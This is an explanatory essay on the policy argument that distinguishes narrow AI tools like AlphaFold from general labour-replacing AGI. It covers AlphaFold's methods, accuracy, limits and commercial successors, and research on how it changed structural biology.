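# Automating a task and replacing labour: AlphaFold and where the line is drawn

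## The argument and the terms it needs

AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for it. Many people who oppose building AI that can do all human work point to AlphaFold as the kind of AI they want more of.

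The argument rests on a distinction between task-specific automation and general labour replacement. Task-specific automation means building a system for only one task, or a few related tasks, where a task is a definable piece of work such as finding a protein's structure. General labour replacement means building systems to do whole categories of human work, up to all of it. A job is a bundle of tasks, so automating one task usually changes the job but leaves the person in it, while a system that can do every task leaves no work for that person to do.

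Two more terms mark the far end of the scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all people at nearly all of it.

### The premises

No campaigner sets the argument out in quite this form, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Automating a chosen task can help people who keep control of the goal.
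2. Building systems to replace people in general is a different act. It takes away their control of the goal and their place in the work together, across the whole economy, and they may be unable to reverse it.
3. An act like that needs consent and safety assurance before it starts. Consent means agreement by those affected, through a contract, a vote, a law or another process they can refuse. Safety assurance means evidence, open to outside checking, that a system will not cause serious harm.
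4. Builders of AGI and superintelligence have neither.

If all four hold, a person can welcome AlphaFold and oppose AGI without contradiction.

Anthony Aguirre gives the fullest version of the argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He argues that companies want AGI because it can replace workers "one-for-one", whereas less capable systems can only assist workers or displace some of them. As evidence, he cites the definition of AGI published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". He would let humanity go further one day, but only with strong safety guarantees and after a worldwide discussion.

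Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the same institute, compares AI with other industries. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 interview, he asked for AI companies to follow the same rule as drug companies and restaurants, which cannot release a product until it meets a safety standard. He said AI companies would then compete on "curing cancer and other things" instead of racing to replace people. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, asks for both of the conditions in the third premise. According to its *FAQ*, it wants to ban only more powerful general AI systems, and only until developers can build them to be provably safe and the public has them under democratic control.

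Among these allies, PauseAI worries mainly about human extinction. Aguirre shares that worry, but he also thinks that even a perfectly obedient AGI would wreck the labour market and concentrate power in a few companies. A proof of safety would address only some of his concerns, so consent has to be a separate condition.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. Employers have automated tasks for two centuries, mostly without asking the people who did them, so a sceptic can fairly ask why automating the last task should differ in kind from automating the first. Aguirre answers with a scheme for sorting AI systems.

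### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks, which others would call capability. He explains what counts as strong in each property in an appendix to his essay.

| Property | What counts as strong | Examples | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
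| Autonomy | Carries out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks outside its deliberate training, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero (a DeepMind game-playing system) | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

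He claims that people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, and that the acute danger begins when a system has all three at a high level. A very capable system that only predicts protein shapes cannot run a company, and a general system that only answers questions leaves the action to its user. A system with all three properties can choose how to do a task, carry it out and move on to whatever comes next, which is what makes a human worker useful. On this view, the same combination of properties would let a system replace people wholesale and escape their control.

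*Keep the Future Human* defines safe tools in its ninth chapter, "Engineering the future". Its example there of a capable but narrow system is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The passage does not mention AlphaFold, but Aguirre lists it under narrow AI in a table of AI types and describes it in the appendix as strong in intelligence but not in generality. According to a footnote, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

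In a 2025 talk in Lisbon, Tegmark listed AlphaFold and self-driving cars among controllable tools with one or two of the three "superpowers", according to *The 95% AI*, an AI-written summary by the organiser, Web Summit. The title refers to his claim that 95% of Americans prefer such tools to superintelligence. Even if that figure is right, an opinion poll is not consent in the sense of the third premise, because answering a poll doesn't give anyone the power to refuse. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for public support as well as scientific agreement on safety.

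Aguirre accepts that tools can still do harm under his scheme. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. Both can hurt their owner, but only the tiger is dangerous by nature. He expects systems with two strong properties to take "major efforts to manage". He also concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. He would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

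His rules depend on how many strong properties a system has. A system with one, such as AlphaFold, could be trained without permission but might need a safety case before release, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a set limit. A system with all three would need a national authority's approval before training began. He would ban the development of any system that exceeded a fixed amount of computation until governments agreed to lift the cap.

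Aguirre would permit both narrow and general-purpose AI systems, provided the general-purpose ones stay near human level and under firm control. A narrow system works in one domain with fixed kinds of input and output, while a general-purpose model can take on many kinds of task without being rebuilt. His "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under a human user's direction instead of pursuing goals of its own, includes coding and research assistants built on general-purpose models. It also includes some agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, if they are limited enough. AlphaFold is among the safest systems he would allow, so we can learn little from it about the assistants near the limit of what he would permit.

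Keep the Future Human predicts that if governments stop AGI, far fewer people will lose whole jobs to AI agents, but "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years". Aguirre expects society to need some form of universal basic income or assets, and a cultural shift towards valuing work that is hard to automate. Keep the Future Human, the campaigners' leading text, therefore promises that people will still be in charge while they deal with job losses, but not that tools will spare jobs.

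### "More things like AlphaFold"

The best-known endorsement of building narrow tools first comes from Hassabis, who is himself building AGI. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In April 2026, Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* and asked what had been gained and lost by taking the faster path.

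He answered that he would ideally have liked a joint effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best scientists making sure they understood each step towards AGI before taking the next. It might have taken a decade or two longer, but humanity would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have kept building narrow systems "like AlphaFold, which does a specific purpose and only that purpose". He blamed commercial pressure and the rivalry between the United States and China for the race that happened instead.

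But he also saw benefits in the race. It speeds up progress. The public uses systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, so society experiences the change gradually rather than in one shock. Millions of users also find faults that no in-house test would.

Hassabis was already urging caution a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls Hassabis telling him in November 2022 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". At a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event, he was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and calling for "smart regulation".

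The remark only partly supports the argument. Hassabis wanted to delay AGI, not rule it out. His reason was safety assurance: scientists should understand what they are building. In his answer to Abram, he did not mention workers or their agreement. He also said that the narrow systems might draw on general methods developed on the way to AGI, and that he took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that those methods were ready for problems like protein structure. If he is right, a ban on the general programme could also prevent some of the narrow tools from being built, though it is hard to say how many. AlphaFold used little computation, which suggests that tools of its kind do not need the giant training runs that Aguirre wants to cap, though they may still need ideas from the general programme.

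### What automation does to workers

Labour economists have a standard way of thinking about automation, and it gives the second premise a firmer footing than a feeling that AGI is different. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives to a person or to a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When a machine becomes able to do a task, three things can happen to the demand for human work:

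- Displacement: the people who did the task lose it, and each unit of output needs less labour.
- The productivity effect: the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do.
- New tasks: work appears that did not exist before, such as checking the machine's output.

The net result depends on their relative size, so a single tool can leave an occupation larger or smaller. It can also affect people in the same occupation differently. A machine is a substitute for someone if it lowers demand for that person's work, and a complement if it raises the value of that work. Drafting software is a substitute for an employee who only drafts and a complement to a colleague who takes the drafts to clients.

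The more of the work software takes over, the more sales must grow to keep the same staff employed. Suppose an agency sells 100 reports a month and each takes ten hours, four of them spent drafting, for a total of 1,000 hours. If software takes over the drafting, the same 100 reports need only 600 hours. If lower prices then raise sales to about 167 reports, the total returns to 1,000 hours and the agency can keep all its staff. If the software instead takes over nine of the ten hours, sales must grow tenfold. In general, if machines take over a share *a* of the hours, output must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to keep total hours the same. That factor grows without limit as *a* approaches one, and when *a* equals one, no increase in demand restores any hours.

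New tasks could still provide work for the staff, as they often have in the past. A narrow tool cannot do those new tasks, but a system that can learn any task can learn them too. General replacement removes the two things that have offset displacement before, the productivity effect and new tasks for people. This is the best economic reason for treating it as a different act from automating a task, though it doesn't establish where between the two the offsets begin to fail.

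Aguirre relies on a more careful version of the same idea. Keep the Future Human cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise with productivity as machines take over more parts of jobs, up to a point, and then collapse while productivity keeps rising. Aguirre concludes that stopping short of AGI secures "the productivity without the vanished human wages". This is too confident, because it holds only if the systems he would permit are not capable enough to make wages collapse. His own forecast of huge displacement gives some reason to doubt that this is true for every occupation.

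### Bottlenecks

The task model also raises the most serious difficulty for people who would settle for tools, which is bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. In a hypothetical 100-week research project, one task takes five weeks. Automating that task so that it takes no time would cut the project to 95 weeks, making it about 5% faster (100/95 ≈ 1.05). Making every task ten times faster would cut it to ten weeks, a tenfold gain.

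Drug development looks much like this. Hassabis told Abram that a protein's structure is "only one small part of the drug discovery process". Chemists must still find a compound that binds to the right place on the protein and to little else in the body, and the compound must then go through trials. By his figures, an average drug takes about ten years, and only about a tenth of candidates get through all the clinical stages. People who favour general automation, such as the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, can use the arithmetic to argue that a world with only tools like AlphaFold would miss most of the benefits AI could bring.

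This arithmetic can understate the gain or overstate it. It takes the project as given, but a cheap, fast step can change which projects people start. Hassabis gave the examples of researchers on crops and on neglected tropical diseases, who lacked the money to work out structures in the laboratory and can now go straight to the question that interests them. The tenfold figure also assumes that every task speeds up tenfold. If a single five-week step doesn't speed up at all, the project takes 14.5 weeks, the gain drops to about sevenfold, and that step takes up a third of the time. A clinical trial has such a step, because it has to wait to see whether patients recover, and more intelligence may not shorten that wait much.

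Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that rushing would be the worse mistake, because if humanity waits, "almost everyone" can still have the benefits later, but if it rushes and loses control, nobody can. The argument is weakest for the people whom "almost" leaves out. Hassabis's careful path might have taken ten or twenty years more, and some people who are seriously ill now would die before the end of it. Whether that outweighs the risk of losing control depends on how large the risk is and how much of the benefit narrow tools can bring in the meantime.

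### Four questions

A company can call any system a "tool", so the label can't be used to decide whether a particular system automates a task or replaces labour. Four questions are more useful, and they apply equally to a program for one laboratory task and to a company that wants to automate every job.

How much of the work did the system take over? The answer should include how many tasks within a job it took over and what happened to the rest. Who agreed to it? A union contract counts as consent if the people who will work beside the system or lose work to it could have voted the contract down, but an employer's decision to buy the software does not. What showed that it was safe? A test that outsiders can repeat counts for more than a developer's own assurance, and the answer should include whether the evidence came before or after release. Who gained or lost? The same change can have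 different effects on patients, customers, shareholders and workers, and even on two workers in one office.

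## AlphaFold: how one scientific task was automated

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, usually several hundred of them. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Someone designing a drug to block a protein therefore wants to know its structure, meaning the positions of its atoms.

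Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from its gene, but finding its structure by experiment is slow. In 2020 public databases held about 180 million sequences and only about 170,000 structures, according to DeepMind's announcement of its result, *AlphaFold* (2020). AlphaFold automated the step from sequence to structure.

### How laboratories find a structure

In their economic study of AlphaFold, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) describe an experimental process that can fail at many steps. A team copies the gene for the protein, gets host cells to make the protein from it, and purifies the product. Then the team works out where the atoms are, usually in one of two ways.

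In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and record the pattern of scattered X-rays. The pattern gives the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases (where each wave is in its cycle), and calculating the protein's structure requires both. Crystallographers usually work out the phases by molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess. Without a good guess, they may be unable to interpret their data.

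In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which needs no crystal, the team flash-freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and images them with an electron microscope. The copies lie at random angles, so software can combine hundreds of thousands of flat images into a three-dimensional map of the protein's density. The map is often too blurred to show single atoms, and someone has to fit a model of the atoms into it. A third method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), works on proteins in solution, but only on fairly small ones.

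Determining a single protein structure by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. The Protein Structure Initiative (2000–2017) tried to do this work on an industrial scale, but it produced published structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, at $66,000 to $138,000 per structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of such work, experiments had covered 17% of the residues in human proteins.

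Biologists had long hoped to compute structures instead. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that a protein's sequence should be enough to determine its shape. But a chain of only 100 residues can take more than 10^100 shapes, far too many to try one by one, and no formula could reliably distinguish the right shape from others that were nearly right.

### From a sequence to coordinates

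AlphaFold2, the version that DeepMind announced in 2020, does not try out shapes one by one. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a neural network that goes directly from a sequence to coordinates. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user supplies a sequence. Standard search tools look through databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and line them up in a table with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. The software can also fetch known structures of related proteins, but it often does well without them.
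2. The network looks for positions that vary together. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so correlated changes are a clue that two residues are close in space even when they are far apart along the chain.
3. It keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, which holds its current estimate of how the two sit relative to each other. A stack of 48 network blocks updates both tables, and each table feeds into the other. Many of the updates work on three residues at a time, because the distances in any real object must obey the triangle inequality: the distance from *i* to *j* cannot exceed the distance from *i* to *k* plus the distance from *k* to *j*.
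4. A second part of the network turns the pair table into a shape. It treats each residue as a loose rigid piece, with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place. It can break the chain along the way, so that one region can settle without dragging the rest with it.
5. The result goes back into the same network as an input, and the process repeats a few times.
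6. The output is a position for every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue. A separate estimate gives the likely error in the relative position of each pair of residues, which matters when the network has two halves of a protein right but is unsure how they fit together.

The network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 residues. Some proteins need more of the network's blocks than others. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate shapes and found that one bacterial protein had reached its final form within the first few blocks, while a small protein from the COVID-19 virus went through several rearrangements and needed almost the whole network.

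AlphaFold also gives each prediction a confidence score. On 10,795 protein chains that the network had not seen in training, these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the real accuracy. Users can therefore use the scores to judge which predictions to distrust, but the scores don't guarantee that any one prediction is accurate.

### Decades of public data

DeepMind trained the network to predict structures already known from experiments, adjusting it to reduce the error. To calculate the main error measure, DeepMind aligned the predicted and true structures on one residue, measured how far each atom was from its true place, and repeated this for every other residue. It capped large distances so that a few large errors would not outweigh the rest.

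The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the 1970s. At $100,000 each, its 170,000 structures would have cost about $17 billion. That is consistent with *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), which credits "many billions of dollars in public investment" with producing the data. Training the network was cheap by comparison, taking about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

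DeepMind also trained AlphaFold2 partly on the system's own predictions. It first trained a network on experimentally determined structures, used that network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, and kept the confident predictions. These supplied three-quarters of the examples used to train the final network.

### The blind test of 2020

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest that structural biologists have run every two years since 1994. They set it up because some successes that people claimed in the early 1990s seemed to involve proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. The organisers collect proteins whose structures are unpublished and send only the sequences to the competing teams. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made which prediction. According to *Protein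 structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the targets are harder than average because the organisers choose proteins that will challenge the best methods.

The main score is the global distance test (GDT):

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its experimental position, P2 is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the 2020 assessors, explain that a score of 20 is close to random and 50 means the overall fold is right. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, informally treats a score of about 90 as competitive with an experiment.

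AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 in the fourteenth round, CASP14, and 87.0 on the hardest class of targets. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on a larger set of newer structures without close relatives in the training data and measured a median error of 1.46 ångströms over whole chains, so its accuracy was not limited to the contest's targets.

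The predictions were so good that one assessor said the anonymous group 427 was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could check for cheating with a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew, so the group could not have copied it. They had held X-ray data on the protein for almost ten years but could not solve the structure because they lacked the phases. When they used group 427's prediction as the starting guess for molecular replacement, they solved it readily.

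In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. A year later it expanded the database to over 200 million structures, covering almost every protein biologists had catalogued.

### Why it became the favourite example

Much of AlphaFold2's appeal to campaigners comes from how little it can do. It takes a protein sequence and returns coordinates, and it cannot take any other action or pursue a goal after the calculation ends. Users can test a doubtful prediction by experiment, and the confidence scores show which parts are least certain. The code and predictions are free, so a laboratory that cannot afford cryo-EM can use them as easily as a drug company can.

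AlphaFold also has a better claim to consent than most automation. Structural biologists had spent 26 years running CASP, a contest that invited anyone to automate a step of crystallographers' work, and had put their results in an open archive. But DeepMind did not hold a vote among crystallographers, and CASP's organisers could not speak for everyone whose work might change, so this falls short of an agreement that people could have refused.

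The same features make AlphaFold hard to repeat. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed what makes a problem suit this kind of AI: a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. He thinks many problems fit. But protein structure fitted unusually well, because thousands of laboratories had already recorded the right answers in one public archive and a neutral body had spent decades refining the test. A campaigner who wants more systems like AlphaFold should probably start by asking for more archives like the Protein Data Bank.

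### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold2 predicts one shape for one chain, but many proteins change shape as they work, and many bind other molecules, such as a metal ion or a drug, that alter their form. AlphaFold2 does not take these molecules into account, although it sometimes gets the shape right anyway because similar proteins in its training data had the same partner. *AlphaFold two years on*, DeepMind's own review (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), also lists the effects of single mutations among the things AlphaFold2 cannot yet predict. That is a serious gap in medicine, where a doctor may want to know what one changed residue does. Researchers have found ways to make the network predict alternative shapes, for instance by giving it only some of the related sequences.

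Some proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, called disordered regions. AlphaFold2 still outputs coordinates for these regions, which a careless user could mistake for a structure. But it usually gives them low confidence scores, reliably enough that researchers now use low scores to find disordered regions. Accuracy also drops substantially when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences, because there are too few correlated mutations to learn from.

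Even where a protein has a stable shape, the predictions are less exact than the CASP scores might suggest. Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with 215 recent crystal structures and found a median difference of 1.0 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.6. In low-confidence regions the difference rose to 3.5. Terwilliger says in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that even among the highest-confidence predictions, about 10% had very substantial errors, making those parts useless for detailed work such as drug design. His team concluded that a prediction is a very useful hypothesis and that experiments are still needed to confirm the details.

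AlphaFold's models sometimes score better than experimental structures. In a study of 904 human proteins that Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite, AlphaFold's model scored significantly better on a quality measure than the published NMR structure in 30% of cases, and worse in only 2%.

### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, addresses the largest of these gaps. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most traditional drugs. Isomorphic is a drug company that Hassabis founded in 2021 within Google's parent, Alphabet. He runs it alongside DeepMind.

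AlphaFold 3 was weakest on the cases a drug designer might care about most. When a protein and a small molecule were unlike anything in its training data, it placed the molecule correctly only about a quarter of the time, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic Labs' newer system, IsoDDE, does so about half the time. It also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind and finds binding sites that stay hidden until something binds there. These are the company's own figures, from a February 2026 technical report, and the gap between the two systems narrows on more familiar structures. The company says that knowing structures was not enough to run a drug programme on a computer.

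Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, bringing its total to $7.7 billion, and it has research agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. It has yet to test a drug on people, and no regulator has approved an AI-designed drug. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said that month that its drug work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings" (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). In January, Hassabis had expected the first clinical trials by the end of the year. When the funding was announced, he would not give a new date, but he said that the company had more than 20 programmes under way and would have more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*).

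IsoDDE also lacks several features that made AlphaFold2 attractive. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it as they checked AlphaFold2, and it handles a growing share of drug design instead of one step. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says it combines the engine with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason over biological systems. This does not make IsoDDE dangerous, and it is still a long way from a system that could do any job. But over five years, the line of work that began with AlphaFold2 has become somewhat less like the example that campaigners cite.

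### Misuse of a narrow tool

A narrow system can be easy to control and still help someone do harm. Biological design tools, which are AI systems that propose proteins or other molecules with a chosen property, could help a chemist find a medicine or help someone else design a toxin. The danger comes from the user's intentions and the tool's competence, so it can arise without autonomy or generality. Aguirre makes an exception for virology systems for this reason.

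AlphaFold2 predicts protein structures and does not design proteins, but its predictions can help with design. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe how researchers have one program propose new proteins, then use AlphaFold's confidence scores to discard those unlikely to work. In one project, this raised the success rate for proteins that bind a chosen target by 8 to 30 times. That project had a legitimate purpose. Someone with a harmful purpose would still need skill and equipment to make the molecule and get it to work, but a better filter would also save them failed attempts.

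Hassabis said in his Nobel lecture that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics to make sure that AlphaFold's benefits outweighed its risks. This was a sensible precaution, but it is weak evidence of safety because outsiders can't repeat it. CASP was an unusually good public test of AlphaFold2's accuracy, but accuracy doesn't make misuse less likely and, if anything, makes the tool more useful to a bad actor.

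DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code at once but, as Mohnen and Gans note, released AlphaFold 3 through a restricted server for non-commercial use. A server's operator can see what people request and refuse some requests, while anyone can run downloaded code in private. But a ban on commercial use does little to stop a malicious user. The ban also kept drug companies from using AlphaFold 3 for free in the year that Isomorphic signed its first deals with them. Safety and profit both favoured restricting access, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of how much weight DeepMind gave to misuse.

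### A narrow tool from an AGI laboratory

Hassabis and his co-founders set up DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and they started with games because games were a good testing ground. The same laboratory later produced AlphaFold. A defender of AGI research can therefore argue that campaigners want its benefits without the research itself.

AlphaFold2 drew less on AGI research than this suggests. The general methods it uses had already been published, and any laboratory could use them. They include attention layers, which let the network weigh some parts of the input more heavily than others, and a training exercise in which it fills in masked parts of the sequence table. Both came from language processing. Much of the rest is specific to proteins, such as the updates on triangles of residues. Academic biologists had supplied other important ideas. They had used correlated mutations to look for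 contacts since the 1990s, had applied deep learning to the problem by 2017, and after the 2018 contest proposed training a single network to predict structure from sequence.

They had not combined the pieces, though. At CASP14 the next best method had almost three times AlphaFold2's error, and Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many in the field expected it. DeepMind had given a team four years, strong engineers and Google's chips. In 2021 academic researchers published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, but only after DeepMind had presented its approach at the contest. They showed that a university group could follow DeepMind's lead, which is easier than building the first such system.

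AlphaFold therefore shows that a narrow tool can work without AGI, but it might have taken longer to build without a rich company that wanted AGI. A ban on AGI would leave the Protein Data Bank and the published methods in place, and governments could pay for teams like DeepMind's. Isomorphic's $7.7 billion suggests that private investors might pay as well, at least where the product is a drug. But Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind and still draws on Alphabet's money. If its new agents run on general-purpose models, it also depends on the kind of AI that campaigners hope narrow tools can replace.

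## What AlphaFold did to the work of structural biologists

Structural biology is a good place to look for evidence that a narrow tool can put specialists out of work. Biologists gained free access to AlphaFold2's predictions in July 2021, and the Protein Data Bank records the structures that laboratories solved by experiment before and after that date.

Several research teams have studied those records. They agree that laboratories kept doing experiments but disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led the laboratories towards unfamiliar proteins or back to familiar ones.

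### Laboratories kept doing experiments

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) looked for the most obvious sign of replacement, a fall in the number of structures that laboratories solve. They started with all 234,092 structures in the Protein Data Bank up to March 2025. Teams sometimes deposit hundreds of near-identical structures at once, so Hill and Stein counted each such batch as one. They excluded anything that was not a protein, as well as proteins from the COVID-19 virus, which could have distorted the trend. They also left out the final twelve months, because researchers can keep a deposit confidential for up to a year. This left 61,638 structures from 2017 to March 2024.

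Laboratories deposited structures as fast after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021 as before, or slightly faster, and published about as many papers on them, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. A laboratory typically deposits a structure 11 months after collecting the data, so many deposits in late 2021 came from experiments that predated the release. But by early 2024 more than 60% came from data collected after it, so leftover projects can't explain the steady output.

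AlphaFold2 could still have replaced some experiments if laboratories had used it for the easy proteins and moved on to the hard ones. To check, Hill and Stein looked up AlphaFold2's confidence score for each protein whose structure a laboratory had solved. A move to harder proteins would have lowered the average score. It fell by about one point out of 100, a small drop given that the scores have a standard deviation of more than ten.

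Hill and Stein attach two caveats. First, many structural biologists have tenure and may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, even if the new structures add little to the predictions. Steady publication in the best journals is evidence against this, but it is not conclusive, since the referees often come from the same field. Second, substitution may come later, as the models improve and scientists learn to trust them. The deposits that Hill and Stein analysed stop in March 2024, before the release of the more capable AlphaFold 3.

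Hill and Stein's evidence is also limited to structures and papers. They did not survey structural biologists or measure jobs, pay or hours. A field can keep up its output with fewer staff if each structure takes less work, and AlphaFold2 seems to have made some structures easier to solve.

### Predictions as a starting point for experiments

About three-quarters of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample came from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers solved almost 90% of those using molecular replacement, which needs a similar structure as a first guess. Before 2021, that guess nearly always came from an earlier experiment. As a rule of thumb, the method works if the two proteins share at least 30% of their sequence, so crystallographers often had to use a slower technique when no related protein had a known structure.

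AlphaFold2 could supply the missing first guess. To see whether crystallographers used it that way, Hill and Stein compared each new protein with every protein that laboratories had solved before it, and recorded the closest match. Before AlphaFold2's release, molecular replacement produced just under half of the structures for proteins with no match. That share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. For proteins with close relatives, molecular replacement already produced over 90% of the structures, and its share rose by only five to seven points.

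Crystallographers can also report the source of the starting model they used to solve a structure. By early 2024, AlphaFold2 predictions made up more than half of the reported starting models for proteins without a solved relative, compared with about a tenth for proteins with one. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold2 complemented the experiments, but it applies to a small share of structures, because only 13% of those in the sample lacked a relative similar enough to use.

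A tool that complements researchers' work can still reduce the number of people a laboratory needs. Suppose each structure takes 1,000 hours of work and a prediction saves 100 of them. A laboratory that keeps producing the same number of structures then needs a tenth less labour, but this reduction would not be visible in the Protein Data Bank. The real saving may be smaller, because the team must still make the protein, purify it and grow the crystal. Laboratories may also have spent the time they saved on harder proteins.

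There is some evidence that they did. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that structures from papers that cite AlphaFold2 fitted their X-ray data less well than other structures from the same period, but that the data were also blurrier. Among structures with equally sharp data, they found no difference in quality, which suggests that the poorer fit was not due to sloppy work. Scientists were apparently using AlphaFold2 on proteins that give poor crystals, including some they might otherwise have abandoned.

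### Research on proteins that nobody had solved

Most biologists who need a protein's structure do not solve it themselves. Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found that fertilisation depends on Bouncer, a protein on the egg, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no solved structure and no known role in reproduction. The prediction led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer. They tested the idea by experiment and published the results in *Cell* in 2024.

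To find out whether such cases were common, Hill and Stein used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates an effect by comparing how an exposed group and a less exposed group change over time. Laboratories had solved the structures of some proteins before July 2021, so biologists learned little from the predictions for those proteins. For the rest, the prediction was often the first structure anyone had seen. If AlphaFold2 stimulated research, the number of papers about the unsolved proteins should have grown relative to the number about the solved ones.

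They followed 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators read the literature and link each important paper to the proteins it concerns. Laboratories had solved about 8% of these proteins. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures, since they wanted to measure the research that uses them, and calculated the effect in proportional terms:

relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

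The comparison uses proportions because the two groups started so far apart. From 2017 to 2020, the average solved protein had 4.83 papers and the average unsolved one had 0.55. It would be unreasonable to expect equal gains in papers but reasonable to expect similar growth rates, which the two groups had before 2021.

After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the increase was 35 to 40%. In papers on gene expression, disease and interactions between proteins, the increase came late but reached 60 to 100% in 2024.

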